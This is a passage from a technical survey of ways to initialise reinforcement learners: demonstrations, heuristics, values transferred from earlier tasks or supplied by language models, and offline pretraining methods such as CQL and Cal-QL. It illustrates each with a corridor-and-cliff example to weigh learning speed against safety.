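Performance fell temporarily in each experiment just after the learner took control. In the first corridor, the robot was slower after five runs of its own than it had been at the end of the first phase. Smart and Kaelbling attribute the drop to demonstrations being fairly predictable and containing little that is new. Once the learned policy controls the robot, it gets into more unfamiliar situations, and performance suffers until the learner has learned from them. In the corridor the robot only took some extra steps, but a machine that can crash would face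 these situations just after the teacher stopped controlling it. Smart and Kaelbling used their own judgement to decide when to switch and left open whether a program could do so, a question that later methods address.

### Demonstrations at the start or throughout

Smart and Kaelbling gave all their demonstrations at the start. Driessens and Džeroski compared this with spreading the same number of demonstrations through training, using simulated tasks in which the learner had to rearrange ten blocks, which can be arranged in about 59 million ways. The learner received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the fewest possible moves, and 0 otherwise.

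Their learner is *relational*, which means it describes a state by facts about objects, such as "block a is on block b". After each episode, its own or the teacher's, it turns every step into an example with a state, an action and an estimated Q-value, and passes these examples to a regression algorithm. They tried two algorithms, TG and RIB. TG builds a decision tree that sorts examples by yes-or-no questions and gives each group one value. RIB stores examples and predicts a new example's value by averaging the values of the most similar stored ones.

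In the hardest task, the learner had to put every block on the floor. Only one arrangement satisfies this, and without a teacher the learner never received a reward and learned nothing. With RIB, as few as five perfect demonstrations at the start could be enough for it to learn a nearly optimal policy, while even a hundred did not help with TG.

TG had two problems. It discarded its statistics whenever it split a group in two, so it lost much of what the demonstrations had provided. The perfect demonstrations also contained no bad actions. They showed how values differ between states near the goal and states far from it, but not between good and bad actions in the same state, so TG grouped all the actions together. In an easier task, stacking the blocks, it made no progress during its first hundred perfect demonstrations.

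Driessens and Džeroski solved the problem with worse demonstrations, giving TG 500 runs in which the teacher alternated between a random move and the best one. TG now learned during the demonstrations, and after some further exploration it found the optimal policy for putting every block on the floor.

Spreading perfect demonstrations among the learner's own episodes also worked, because the learner's mistakes provided the missing bad actions. This helped TG a great deal but made little difference to RIB. In Tetris, a thousand demonstrations at the start were no better than none, but with the same number spread through training, the learner scored about twice as high as the teacher. The learner could also request demonstrations from starting positions where it had failed. When the task was to put one particular block on another, this reduced TG's failures from 11% to 3.9%.

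A failed episode does no harm in a simulated blocks world, but it can damage a physical machine. Spreading the demonstrations over training means the learner takes control early, when its values are still poor, and learns about bad actions by taking them.

### The hazard that a safe teacher leaves out

Lin (1991), in *Programming Robots Using Reinforcement Learning And Teaching*, proposed that teaching could both shorten learning and minimise hazards. The experiments support the first claim better than the second. If the teacher always walks the corridor safely, no recorded step ends in a fall, so replaying the recording leaves the ten cliff entries at their default value, however many times the teacher repeats the walk. The entries for harmless actions that the teacher had no reason to take also keep their default value.

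The learner's safety then depends on that default. Suppose the teacher always moves forward and the program replays the runs until the values settle. When the learner takes over, it behaves as follows:

| Default value | Greedy learner | Boltzmann learner, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | tries everything else first and falls ten times | 26–29% chance of a fall per step |
| 0 | repeats the demonstration and never falls | 24–25% chance of a fall per step |
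| −100 | repeats the demonstration and never falls | about 0.004% chance of a fall per step |

With a default of 10, the demonstration does not prevent a single fall, because the optimistic learner chooses the actions the teacher avoided. With a default of 0, the greedy learner is safe only if it never explores. The Boltzmann learner is hardly safer than one with an empty table, because at this temperature a difference of 1 or less between the values of good and untried actions has almost no effect on its choices.

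Estimating the missing values does not solve this problem. When HEDGER falls back on an average of nearby values, it gives a sharp turn towards a drop about the same value as the gentler turns that the teacher made. Filling gaps from neighbouring states would similarly give the bottom of the cliff the average value of the safe cells above it. Both methods prevent absurdly high estimates, but neither has the information to produce a very low one.

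A recording can also make a dangerous action look safe. Lin gives the example of an action that brings a large penalty 80% of the time and no penalty otherwise. If the learner happens to avoid the penalty and then replays that experience many times, it comes to treat the action as harmless. The same could happen if a teacher took a risk and avoided the penalty.

The learner may still discover hazards through its own mistakes, as it did in Lin's grid. But enemies caught the best learner in 31.9% of test games, even after two flawless lessons and 300 training games.

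A teacher could demonstrate bad actions on purpose, as in the half-random runs with the blocks, but nobody would crash a helicopter for a demonstration. A driver can safely show how to recover from a poor position near the edge, which adds useful variety but still leaves out the fall. The designer can instead give every undemonstrated action a very low value, as in the last row of the table. Driessens and Džeroski observe that this would make their learner imitate the teacher. In the corridor, that learner would avoid the cliff, but it would also avoid harmless actions the teacher had never shown, such as stepping onto the plank bridge.

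## Taking initial values from earlier tasks, rules and language models

A designer without a teacher for the task can set the learner's initial values using a rule of thumb, values learned in earlier tasks, or a language model's guesses. These sources can also give a low value to an action that no teacher would perform.

### Rules of thumb

*Decision Theory-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fast Learning* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2024) uses simple hand-written rules in two simulated tasks. In Cart Pole, a push to the right scores the pole's rightward lean divided by 12 degrees, the angle beyond which an episode ends, and a push to the left scores the negative of that number. When the pole leans 6 degrees to the right, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. In a maze, a move blocked by a wall scores 0, and any other move scores 1 divided by the straight-line distance that would remain to the exit.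 The program turns the scores into preferences and adds them to the outputs of the network that chooses actions. An untrained network's outputs are close to zero, so the rule determines most of the early actions. The rule's weight falls from 1 to 0 during training.

Over 100 runs, the guided learner collected on average up to 184% more reward than the unguided one early in training, and still up to 53% more at the end in large mazes.

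The scale of the scores matters, as it does in Boltzmann exploration. Ten squares from the exit, an open move scores about 0.1 and a blocked one 0. At a temperature of 1, a learner following the rule would choose the open move only about 10% more often than the blocked one, so the temperature needs to be much lower. A cliff would need a score far below zero. The rule's weight also fades with time alone, so a learner that first reaches the dangerous part of a maze late in training gets no help from the rule there.

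### Values from earlier tasks

A robot that has learned to navigate one corridor has a table of values for it. If a new corridor has the same states and actions, a program can copy the table. Otherwise, the designer must supply a mapping that pairs each new state and action with an old one. Matthew Taylor and Peter Stone tested such mappings in simulated football. They took the values that three players had learned while keeping the ball from two opponents and used them as starting values for four players facing three opponents.

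A wrong mapping can be worse than none. Suppose the robot can move left or right, and the cliff is on the left in the old corridor but on the right in the new one. Unless the mapping swaps the two actions, the copied table rates moving toward the wall as deadly and moving toward the cliff as harmless.

Golowich and Moitra (2021) report in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* that, in many experiments, starting from Q-values learned on earlier tasks worked better than ignoring those tasks. They also suggest learning Q-values in a simulator and using them as predictions for the real robot.

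After several tasks, the learner has several old values for each state and action, and the designer must combine them into one. Abel, Jinnai and colleagues (2018), in *Policy and Value Transfer in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, proposed MaxQInit, which takes the highest:

Q₀(s, a) = max over earlier tasks i of Qᵢ(s, a)

If the new task resembles one of the old ones, this value is unlikely to be too low. The initial estimate therefore stays optimistic, which some learning algorithms need for their guarantees, but it leaves less to explore than the highest possible value would. *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that MaxQInit avoids harmful transfer with high probability once the learner has sampled enough tasks. "Harmful" here refers to slower learning rather than to crashes.

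The maximum of the old values is sensitive to a single unusual task. UCOI, which Mehimeh, Tang and Zhao proposed in 2023, moves from the maximum towards the mean as confidence in the old values grows.

Mehimeh and Tang (2025), in *From Task Distributions to Expected Paths Lengths Distributions*, developed LogQInit for tasks in which the only reward is 1 at the goal. If actions have deterministic outcomes and the goal is n steps away after an action, the action's value is γⁿ, and its logarithm is n ln γ. When n follows a normal distribution across tasks, the logarithm of the value does too. LogQInit therefore computes the mean μ and variance σ² of the logarithms of the values from earlier tasks. It then sets the new entry to either the median of the corresponding log-normal distribution, exp(μ), or its mean, exp(μ + σ²/2).

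Suppose γ is 0.9 and, in three earlier tasks, the goal was 2, 5 and 20 more steps away after a given action. The old values are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.12. The average distance is 9 steps, so the median version of LogQInit gives 0.9⁹, or 0.39. In the last two columns of the table below, the same action led off a cliff in the third task, so the old values are 0.81, 0.59 and −100. The table uses a simplified version of UCOI that takes the value halfway between the maximum and the mean.

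| Rule | Start value, no hazard | Start value, one fall | Chance of trying the action per step after one fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (MaxQInit) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 27% |
| Halfway to the mean (UCOI, simplified) | 0.66 | −16 | 6.3% |
| Mean (UCOI at full confidence, simplified) | 0.51 | −33 | 1.2% |
| LogQInit, median | 0.39 | undefined | – |
| LogQInit, mean | 0.55 | undefined | – |

The chances assume Boltzmann exploration with τ = 10 and three other actions at 0. Near a hazard, the maximum is the most dangerous choice, because it gives an action a low initial value only if the action was bad in every earlier task. The mean is safer. LogQInit cannot represent the fall's negative value, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. The lowest old value, −100, would be the safest choice, but a learner starting from it would hardly ever discover that the action is good in the new task.

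Mehimeh and Tang compared the three methods on a 30-by-30 grid with a different goal in each task. The learner solved 100 tasks from scratch, then started 200 new ones from the combined values. The median version of LogQInit earned the most reward on average, except when the goals were so close together that all the methods produced similar value tables. MaxQInit did worst, but its guarantee would have required 767 earlier tasks, not 100.

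Mehimeh and Tang also used a simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley. The median version did best when the tasks differed little, and the mean version when they differed more. They suggest that the more varied tasks called for more cautious exploration. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the formulas, in which the mean is always at least as high as the median and therefore more optimistic.

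The grid had no hazards, and even if it had, average reward would not have shown how often a learner fell into them. Transfer also moves some of the danger to the earlier tasks. In the car experiment, the learner spent 500,000 episodes on each of 100 tasks before the first transfer, which is practical only in a simulator.

### Blending old values into a neural network

A program can't write initial values into a neural network one entry at a time, because each update also changes other values. When states are continuous, the learner rarely visits exactly the same state twice.

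Copying a whole network works if one old task's values can initialize every new task. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) tested MaxQInit on a set of tasks in which one task had the highest values throughout, so each new learner could start from that task's value function. With more varied tasks, the designer would have to keep every old network. Mehimeh (2025), in *Value Function Initialization for Knowledge Transfer and Jump-start in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds that small changes in a task can greatly change a network's Q-values even when the best policy stays much the same.

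Mehimeh's method, DQInit, leaves the new network alone and keeps the old values in a separate table. It divides the continuous states into bins, learns a table of Q-values for each earlier task, and combines the tables with MaxQInit, UCOI or LogQInit. The learner then uses a blend of the table and the network:

Q̃(s, a) = K(s, a) Q_network(s, a) + [1 − K(s, a)] Q_table(s, a)

The weight K measures how familiar the learner is with the action in that bin:

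K(s, a) = [N(s, a)/m]ᵖ

N is the number of visits so far, m is the number after which the learner relies on the network alone, and p controls how sudden the shift to the network is. For the car in the valley, Mehimeh set m to 100 and p to 10. The network's weight is only 0.1% after 50 visits and passes one half only on the 94th. For Cart Pole, with m = 20 and p = 1, the weight reaches one half after ten visits.

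Reducing the weight of an initial value with each visit preserves warnings better than reducing it over time. If the table gives the cliff action a value of −100 and the learner never takes that action, the visit count stays at zero and the warning keeps its full weight however long training lasts. However, a mistaken warning lasts just as long, and the random steps in DQInit's ε-greedy exploration ignore the table, so the learner can still take the cliff action.

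The blend can influence the learner in up to three ways. It can determine the greedy actions, one extra training term can pull the network's values towards the blend, and another can pull the network's policy towards the one that the old table implies. Mehimeh tested these on the car, on Cart Pole with different pole lengths, and on Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing upwards. For each task type, the learner solved 30 earlier versions and then 30 new ones.

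All the starting values improved early performance. LogQInit did best with the car, where the only reward was at the goal, and UCOI did best in Cart Pole, which gives a reward at every step. When the blend was used only to choose actions, performance started strong but often declined later. Using it in all three ways was the most stable. A competing method that borrows an expert's actions for a limited time started better in Cart Pole but lost its advantage as the expert's influence faded. Mehimeh describes the experiments as an initial investigation and warns that coarse bins can generalise too far. A bin that includes both a safe ledge and the edge beyond it would give both the same value.

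### Values from a language model

A language model can supply initial values without earlier tasks of the same kind. In *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics*, Wu (2024) gave GPT-4 a description of a task's states, actions and ending conditions. GPT-4 generated a short program that returns triples, each with a state, an action and a Q-value. The triples mark some actions as promising and others as useless. Wu trained the learner's value network to match these Q-values before the learner took its first step, then continued with ordinary TD3 learning.

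| Simulated task | Promising / useless actions marked | Steps needed by TD3 | Steps with GPT-4's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 2 / 2 | failed | 140,000 |
| One-legged hopper | 0 / 2 | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Two-legged walker | 0 / 2 | 372,000 | 262,000 |
| Humanoid | 0 / 2 | 550,000 | 465,000 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 0 / 1 | 400,000 | 399,000 |

The figures are averages of ten runs. In the walking and hopping tasks, all of GPT-4's triples were warnings, and one or two warnings seem like little information to account for savings of up to a third. GPT-4 supplied no triples for three other tasks. Wu concedes that its predictions get worse as tasks become more complex.

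A follow-up, *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (Wu, 2024), used GPT-4o on 20 tasks with drones, robot arms and other simulated machines. Its method also trains the policy network directly, towards the actions the language model recommends and away from those it rejects. On average, the learner reached a set level of performance 16.87% faster than the best competing method in each task and 55.39% faster than TD3. In four robot-arm tasks, its peak performance was 253.80% above that of the best method in which a language model writes the reward function. One of those methods, Eureka, normally revises its rewards over several rounds but was limited to one in this comparison.

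Wu started 20 learners per task and dropped the weaker ten early in training, which makes the average result look better. A separate test shows that this selection does not explain most of the gain. TD3 alone failed in three of the four robot-arm tasks within a million steps. With the language model's values but no selection, it succeeded in all four, and selection then reduced the number of steps by another 4% to 41%. A more serious drawback for safety is that each learner explores for 5,000 steps before it receives the values, and a robot could break in that time. The earlier version has its values from the start.

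The follow-up also tested five language models by prompting each for values ten times. Four gave correct values every time, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 60% of cases. The models date from 2024, so these error rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Rating a bad action too low does no harm, but if the model rates it too highly, the learner tries it, gets a poor result and lowers the value. Wu describes this as turning the model's errors into extra exploration, which is acceptable in a simulator but not for a robot beside a real cliff.

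The remaining case, a good action rated too low, is harder to correct. Wu's proof that the initial values do not change the final ones applies only to the best policy for the data collected. A learner that avoids the plank bridge collects no data about it, and Wu acknowledges that the gap persists throughout training when the data do not contain the best course of action.

Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), in *Memory Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, store a language model's suggested subgoals and the learner's own successful attempts in a graph, so that the learner can use the model's advice without consulting it constantly. The learner gets extra credit for actions that resemble these earlier successes, while the rewards stay the same. In preliminary tests, the method learned faster early on than standard methods, and its final returns were comparable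 to those of methods that consult the language model often.

### How much good predictions can save

Golowich and Moitra measure the benefit of supplied Q-values by *regret*, the total reward a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. Without supplied Q-values, the best possible guarantee on regret grows as √(SAT) for S states, A actions and T steps, ignoring episode length and logarithmic factors. They ask when supplied Q-values can improve on this guarantee.

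The benefit of initial values depends on which actions they are wrong about, as well as how many. Suppose there is one state and A actions, where the best action earns 1 and each of the others earns slightly less, 1 − Δ. A table that predicts 1 − Δ for every action is wrong only about the best one, but the learner must still try them all to find it, so its regret is at least proportional to A/Δ. If the single error is about an inferior action instead, the regret can fall to about 1/Δ, however many actions there are.

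The predicted value of the best action must therefore be at least as high as its true value. Golowich and Moitra call predictions that meet this condition in every state a *distillation* of the true values. With such predictions, the learner wastes time only on what they call the *fooling set*, F, which contains every inferior action whose prediction is at least as high as the best action's true value, and every best action whose prediction is too high. The guarantee improves from √(SAT) to √(|F|T), where |F| is the size of the set.

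The corridor table with −100 in the cliff entries and 10 everywhere else is a distillation, and it keeps a greedy learner from ever falling. Its fooling set has thirty of the forty entries, so the guarantee improves by only about 13%. This version of the guarantee counts misleading entries but ignores how much damage each one could do, so safety can improve much more than the guarantee does.

If the table undervalues the best action, as with the plank bridge, a learner that trusts it could repeat the second-best choice forever, and its regret would grow with every step. Golowich and Moitra protect against this by reserving some time for exploration. With a single state, the method has two parts:

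1. For a fraction λ of the steps, the learner ignores the predictions and chooses the action with the highest plausible value given its experience so far.
2. Afterwards it follows the predictions but limits each one to the range that its experience supports. If the prediction is 0.1 and the plausible range is 0.6 to 0.8, it uses 0.6.

With many states, errors can build up from step to step, so the full algorithm corrects its predictions in a more elaborate way and decides separately for each state when to stop exploring.

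The guarantee is about √(λSAT) + √(|F|T) with a distillation and about √(SAT/λ) with arbitrary predictions. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 cuts the exploration term, √(λSAT), to a tenth if the predictions are good, but makes the guarantee ten times worse if they are bad.

This protects the learner's long-run reward but does not protect the robot. The exploration that uncovers an undervalued bridge is optimistic, so it also leads the robot to try the cliff. If a fall is unacceptable, the designer has to restrict exploration to actions known to be safe, or trust the warnings and accept that some may be wrong.

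### Trading a shorter horizon for bias

Supplied values can also reduce how far ahead the learner has to look. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a guess h(s) at the value of each state, which they call a *heuristic*. They then change both the reward and the discount factor:

new reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

new discount factor = λγ

This λ is unrelated to the one in Golowich and Moitra's method. At λ = 1, the learner faces the original task, and at λ = 0 it looks only one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything later. If γ = 0.9, setting λ = 0.5 lowers the discount factor to 0.45, which shortens the horizon from about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps to less than two. With a shorter horizon, the learner needs less experience, but errors in the heuristic bias its policy, so the method raises λ during training.

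If the heuristic is exact, looking one step ahead is enough. In the corridor's eighth cell, a learner with λ = 0 would compare 0.81 for moving forward with 0.73 for pushing against the wall. As with state potentials in reward shaping, the learner would still have to fall once to learn about the cliff.

Suppose the heuristic is right everywhere except in the fifth cell, where it is 5 instead of 0.59. With λ = 0.5, pushing against the wall there brings a new reward of 2.25 on every step, worth about 4.1 in total, while moving towards the goal is worth 0.59. The best policy in the altered task is therefore to stay at the wall, unless λ exceeds about 0.985.

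A heuristic that is too low is less harmful, because it creates no false reward to collect. Cheng and colleagues formalise this with the condition that a heuristic is *improvable*:

h(s) ≤ max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected h(s′) ]

In each state, some action must therefore lead to a value at least as high as the heuristic's value for that state. The error of 5 in the fifth cell breaks this condition, since no action there leads to more than 4.5. If a heuristic is improvable, the bias depends only on how much the heuristic undervalues the states that the best policy visits.

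How a heuristic ranks the states matters more than how high its values are, and adding a constant to all the values makes no difference. In one example with ten states in a row and λ = 0.5, the learner found the best policy when it used the values of a random policy as its heuristic, but not when it used those of a short-sighted policy, even though the short-sighted policy earned more from the starting state.

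Cheng and colleagues tested heuristics on five simulated robots. They wrote the heuristic for a reaching task by hand and fitted the other four to the returns of partly trained policies. The guided learners generally improved faster, though the gain was small for one robot, and the learner for another may have settled on a worse policy. Shortening the horizon without a heuristic brought no further benefit. For the hopper, the best setting kept λ close to 0.95 throughout, so the learner never fully returned to the original task. Cheng and colleagues also prove that methods that learn pessimistic values from recorded data can produce improvable heuristics, with almost no bias if the data cover the states that the best policy visits.

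## Pretraining value networks on recorded data

A designer may have thousands of recorded runs from earlier controllers, other experiments or human operators. In *offline-to-online learning*, a program first trains on these recordings and then continues learning from its own experience. It usually trains two neural networks instead of a table. The *critic* estimates Q-values, and the policy network picks the actions. Each update moves the policy network towards actions with higher estimated Q-values, so errors in the critic cause errors in behaviour.

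### Why unseen actions look too good

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains why ordinary Q-learning often fails on a fixed dataset. As happens when there are only a few demonstrations, a value that is far too high for an unrecorded action can raise the values of earlier states. The policy network makes this worse because it is trained to choose actions with high values, so it tends to choose the overrated ones. An online learner would try the overrated action, get a poor result and correct the value, but a program with only recordings cannot try it.

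Suppose the recordings contain only forward moves through the corridor, and the critic wrongly gives a value of 5 to stepping off the cliff in the ninth cell. The target for moving forward in the eighth cell is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of the correct 0.81. Further updates carry the error back to the first cell, where the value becomes 2.15 instead of 0.39.

The earlier HEDGER algorithm dealt with this by refusing to extrapolate beyond its stored points. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lets the critic extrapolate but adds a penalty for high values. For each recorded step, a common version of its loss is

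loss = w [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec) ] + ½ [ Q(s, a_rec) − target ]²

where a_rec is the recorded action, the sum runs over all actions in the state, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is the ordinary temporal-difference error. The term log Σ exp Q is close to the highest value in the state, so reducing it mostly lowers whichever action currently looks best. Subtracting Q(s, a_rec) pushes the recorded action back up. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) puts it, the temporal-difference error anchors the recorded actions, so the penalty mainly lowers the others.

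In the corridor's tenth cell, the recorded action "forward" has a target of 1. Suppose its value is already correct, but the critic gives the cliff action a value of 3. With w = 1, a step size of 0.5 and only these two actions, the values change as follows:

| Updates | Forward (recorded) | Cliff (never recorded) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 0.40 |

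By the fifth update, the recorded action has the highest estimated value. That estimate rises above 1 for a while, which is consistent with what Kumar and colleagues prove. With a large enough w, the average estimate for the actions the policy would choose is no higher than the policy's true value, but the values of individual recorded actions may still be overestimated.

The penalty provides the low default value that a safe teacher's recordings leave out, but it uses no information about the cliff. A value of 0.40 is low enough to keep a greedy learner from choosing the cliff, but a Boltzmann learner with τ = 10 would still choose it about 48% of the time. CQL would lower the value of the harmless plank bridge in the same way.

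Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs from simulated tasks. On its scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. For a one-legged hopping robot, they compared CQL with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online method, and with copying the recorded actions.

| Training method | Expert recordings | Random and expert recordings |
|---|---|---|
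| SAC on the fixed data | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Copying the recorded actions | 109.0 | 10.1 |
| CQL | 109.9 | 110.5 |

SAC failed even with expert data. Copying the recorded actions worked only when all the data were good, whereas CQL could use the rewards to tell good actions from bad ones. CQL did much worse with a few human demonstrations on a simulated robotic hand, scoring 9.9 at opening a door and 0.2 at moving a ball. The tests measured only return. Training on recorded data can't damage a machine because nothing moves, but a policy this weak has to keep learning by acting.

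### Why pessimistic values collapse

In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found that a critic trained with CQL can make the learner worse as soon as online learning begins. In one simulated task, a pretrained robot arm succeeded about half the time at picking up an object and putting it in the right place. Once online learning began, its success rate fell sharply and took many steps to return to its starting level. The recovery coincided with a jump in the critic's values from far below the true returns to the right range.

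Suppose a good action has a true return of 0.8 and a worse one has 0.3, but pretraining has left their estimated values at −4 and −5. The ranking is correct, so a greedy learner picks the good action. If the learner then tries the worse action while exploring, a step size of 0.5 moves that action's estimate halfway from −5 to 0.3, to −2.35, which is higher than −4. The learner switches to the worse action, whose estimate climbs towards 0.3.

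The good action's value stays at −4 until a random step picks that action again. Four such steps raise it to −1.6, −0.4, 0.2 and then 0.5, which makes it the higher of the two values again. With two actions and ε = 0.1, a random step picks the good action 5% of the time, so four of them take about 80 steps. The mechanism is the same as in the corridor with −10 in every entry, where the first action to receive an update looked best only because the learner had tried it.

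A learner that stores its values in a table would often escape this trap by taking the good action first and correcting its value. With continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, exploration adds noise, so the learner rarely repeats an action exactly. It can therefore form realistic estimates for nearby actions before it does so for the good one, and the policy network moves towards those nearby actions.

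Cal-QL prevents the collapse by limiting how far the penalty can lower a value. It first estimates V_ref(s), the average return that the recorded behaviour earned from state s, by adding up the discounted rewards that followed. It then changes one term of the penalty:

w [ average of max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s)) over the policy's actions − Q(s, a_rec) ]

Once an action's value drops below V_ref, the maximum no longer depends on it, so the penalty stops lowering it. Nakamoto and colleagues call a critic *calibrated* if, in every recorded state, its average value for the policy's actions is at least V_ref.

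If V_ref is 0.5 in the example, pretraining might leave the good action at 0.6 and the worse one at 0.5.

| | Good action (true return 0.8) | Worse action (true return 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| CQL, before the worse action is tried | −4 | −5 |
| CQL, after one try | −4 | −2.35 |
| Cal-QL, before the worse action is tried | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Cal-QL, after one try | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With calibrated values, trying the worse action lowers its estimated value, and the learner keeps the good action. This protection depends on the quality of the recorded behaviour. If V_ref were only 0.1 and the good action's learned value were 0.2, an accurate estimate of 0.3 for the worse action would still be higher. The learner would then switch to an action that is worse than its pretrained policy but better than the recorded behaviour.

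Nakamoto and colleagues compared the methods on eleven simulated tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a robotic hand, with a maximum score of 100. On average, CQL improved from 42 to 71 during online learning, and Cal-QL from 44 to 90. When the hand had to turn a pen, CQL fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. Calibration helped most when the recordings had little variety. In a maze where every recorded run had the same start and goal, CQL's performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. With varied recordings of the same maze, the two did equally well.

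They also measured regret during online learning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Cal-QL averaged 0.22 while CQL averaged 0.41. Unlike a final score, regret includes the bad attempts made during learning. But the rewards in these tasks were for success, so an attempt that ran out of time added as much regret as one that would have broken the hand.

### A good policy with a bad critic

A different collapse can follow when the policy comes from *behavioural cloning*, which copies a teacher's actions but learns no values, so the designer has to add a critic. Suppose a cloned policy steers straight, at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an untrained critic's value estimate happens to increase by 2 for each unit of steering to the right. At a step size of 0.1, each update moves the steering by 0.2, so after five updates the wheel is fully to the right, although no reward has supported the change. CQL's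 values were on the wrong scale but still ranked actions correctly, whereas an untrained critic's ranking is arbitrary. Designers who pair a pretrained language model with a new critic face the same problem.

In *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues studied this on six simulated control tasks. The teachers were trained programs, and each dataset held a million steps from 1,000 of their episodes. The learner first cloned the teacher, then alternated between collecting a large batch of experience with a fixed policy and updating its networks. Performance fell steeply once the updates began, even though the critic had already been trained on the teacher's recordings. Those recordings contain few examples of the actions the teacher avoided, so the critic could still overestimate their value.

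The study tried several remedies:

- **A constant penalty for leaving the cloned policy.** This made the drop smaller, but the learner then had trouble surpassing its starting level.
- **A penalty that fades.** Training began with pure imitation and gradually shifted to the critic's values. The drop disappeared, though the designer had to tune how fast the penalty faded.
- **The teacher's own value gradients.** These tell the policy which way to change each action. Using them early in training also avoided the drop, without any penalty for leaving the cloned policy.
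- **The teacher's actions, filtered by the critic.** The learner copied a teacher's action only where the critic rated it at least as highly as the learner's own. Progress was slower at first but steady, and this version eventually reached the teacher's level.

The success of the teacher's gradients is good evidence that the critic caused the drop, because the gradients replaced the critic's early judgements while the starting policy stayed the same. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues describe their aim as safe improvement, but they measured only return. Their batches still have a practical safety benefit, because a person can inspect each new policy before it controls anything. The performance of Smart and Kaelbling's early robot also dropped because it entered unfamiliar situations after the handover, and a better critic at the start would only partly prevent that drop.

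### Keeping the data, the networks or both

Designers disagree about what to carry over from the recordings. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) introduced RLPD, which keeps the data and does no pretraining. It works in three steps:

1. The policy and the critic start with random weights.
2. The learner acts and stores its experience. Each training batch takes half its examples from the recordings and half from this new experience.
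3. The critic trains several times for every step in the world. *Layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the network, keeps this heavy training stable.

*SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, uses RLPD because it is efficient and simple. The half-and-half rule matters when the dataset is large. If a program puts a million recorded steps and the first 10,000 new ones into the same store, only about 1% of each batch is new. With a large store of mediocre walking data, this simpler approach helped at first but worked less well later, while RLPD kept improving.

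RLPD has no pessimistic values to unlearn, but its first policy is random, so its recorded data would not protect a robot beside a cliff on the first step. Nakamoto and colleagues object that such methods still have to act badly to collect data. When they trained Cal-QL with the same 20 updates per step, it generally matched or exceeded RLPD's final performance and lost less return while learning.

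Warm-Start RL makes the opposite choice, as described in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024). It keeps the networks and drops the recordings:

1. A program pretrains the policy and the critic on the recordings.
2. The pretrained policy acts for a short time, typically a few thousand steps, while both networks stay fixed.
3. Ordinary online learning starts from the pretrained networks, using only the new data and no pessimistic penalty.

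The warm-up gives the critic data from the pretrained policy before any update can damage that policy. Warm-Start RL learned about as fast as, or faster than, methods that kept the old data. The machine is as safe as the pretrained policy during the warm-up, and the risk begins with the first update. The papers on RLPD and Warm-Start RL measure performance and learning speed but not harm.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, keep both the data and the networks, and add a second critic. A new critic with random weights would disrupt the policy, as in the steering example, so they train it while the policy is still fixed:

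1. A program pretrains a policy and a first critic on the recordings.
2. The fixed policy collects some new experience. The second critic trains on this and on the recordings, while the first critic also stays fixed.
3. All three networks learn online, and the policy follows a weighted average of the two critics.

In the second stage, the new critic minimises

loss = L_old(ψ) + L_new(ψ − η∇L_old(ψ))

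where ψ stands for the critic's weights, and L_old and L_new are its temporal-difference errors on the recordings and on the new data. The second term takes a trial step of size η that improves the fit to the recordings, and then measures how well the result fits the new data. This favours weights from which learning on one kind of data also helps with the other.

On nine datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping, this method averaged 104 points, compared with 84 for ordinary TD3 starting from the same pretraining. The largest gain was on random recordings of a two-legged walker, where TD3 scored 0.1 and the two-critic version scored 88. Cal-QL averaged only 65 on these nine datasets, although it led in the mazes and hand tasks. Shin and colleagues report a 30% average improvement across all their tasks, again measured only by return.

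| Method | Recordings during online learning | Pretrained networks | First actions in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | kept | kept | pretrained policy, updated from the start |
| RLPD | kept, half of each batch | none | random policy |
| Warm-Start RL | discarded | kept | fixed pretrained policy |
| Two critics | kept | kept, plus a new critic | fixed pretrained policy |

### A rule for what to preserve

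Such comparisons often contradict each other. Warm-Start RL does far better than RLPD in a large simulated maze, but far worse when a robotic hand has to move a ball to a target. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) explains the reversal by comparing the return of the pretrained policy with that of the recorded behaviour.

They split the best return that the learner reaches online into three parts:

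best return = prior + stability + plasticity

The *prior* is the return of the pretrained policy or the average return in the recordings, whichever is higher. *Stability* is the lowest return during online learning minus the prior, so it is zero or negative. *Plasticity* is the gap between the highest and lowest returns during online learning. If the recordings average 0.4, the pretrained policy starts at 0.6, and its return falls to 0.2 before rising to 0.9, then the prior is 0.6, stability is −0.4 and plasticity is 0.7. They add up to the highest return, 0.9.

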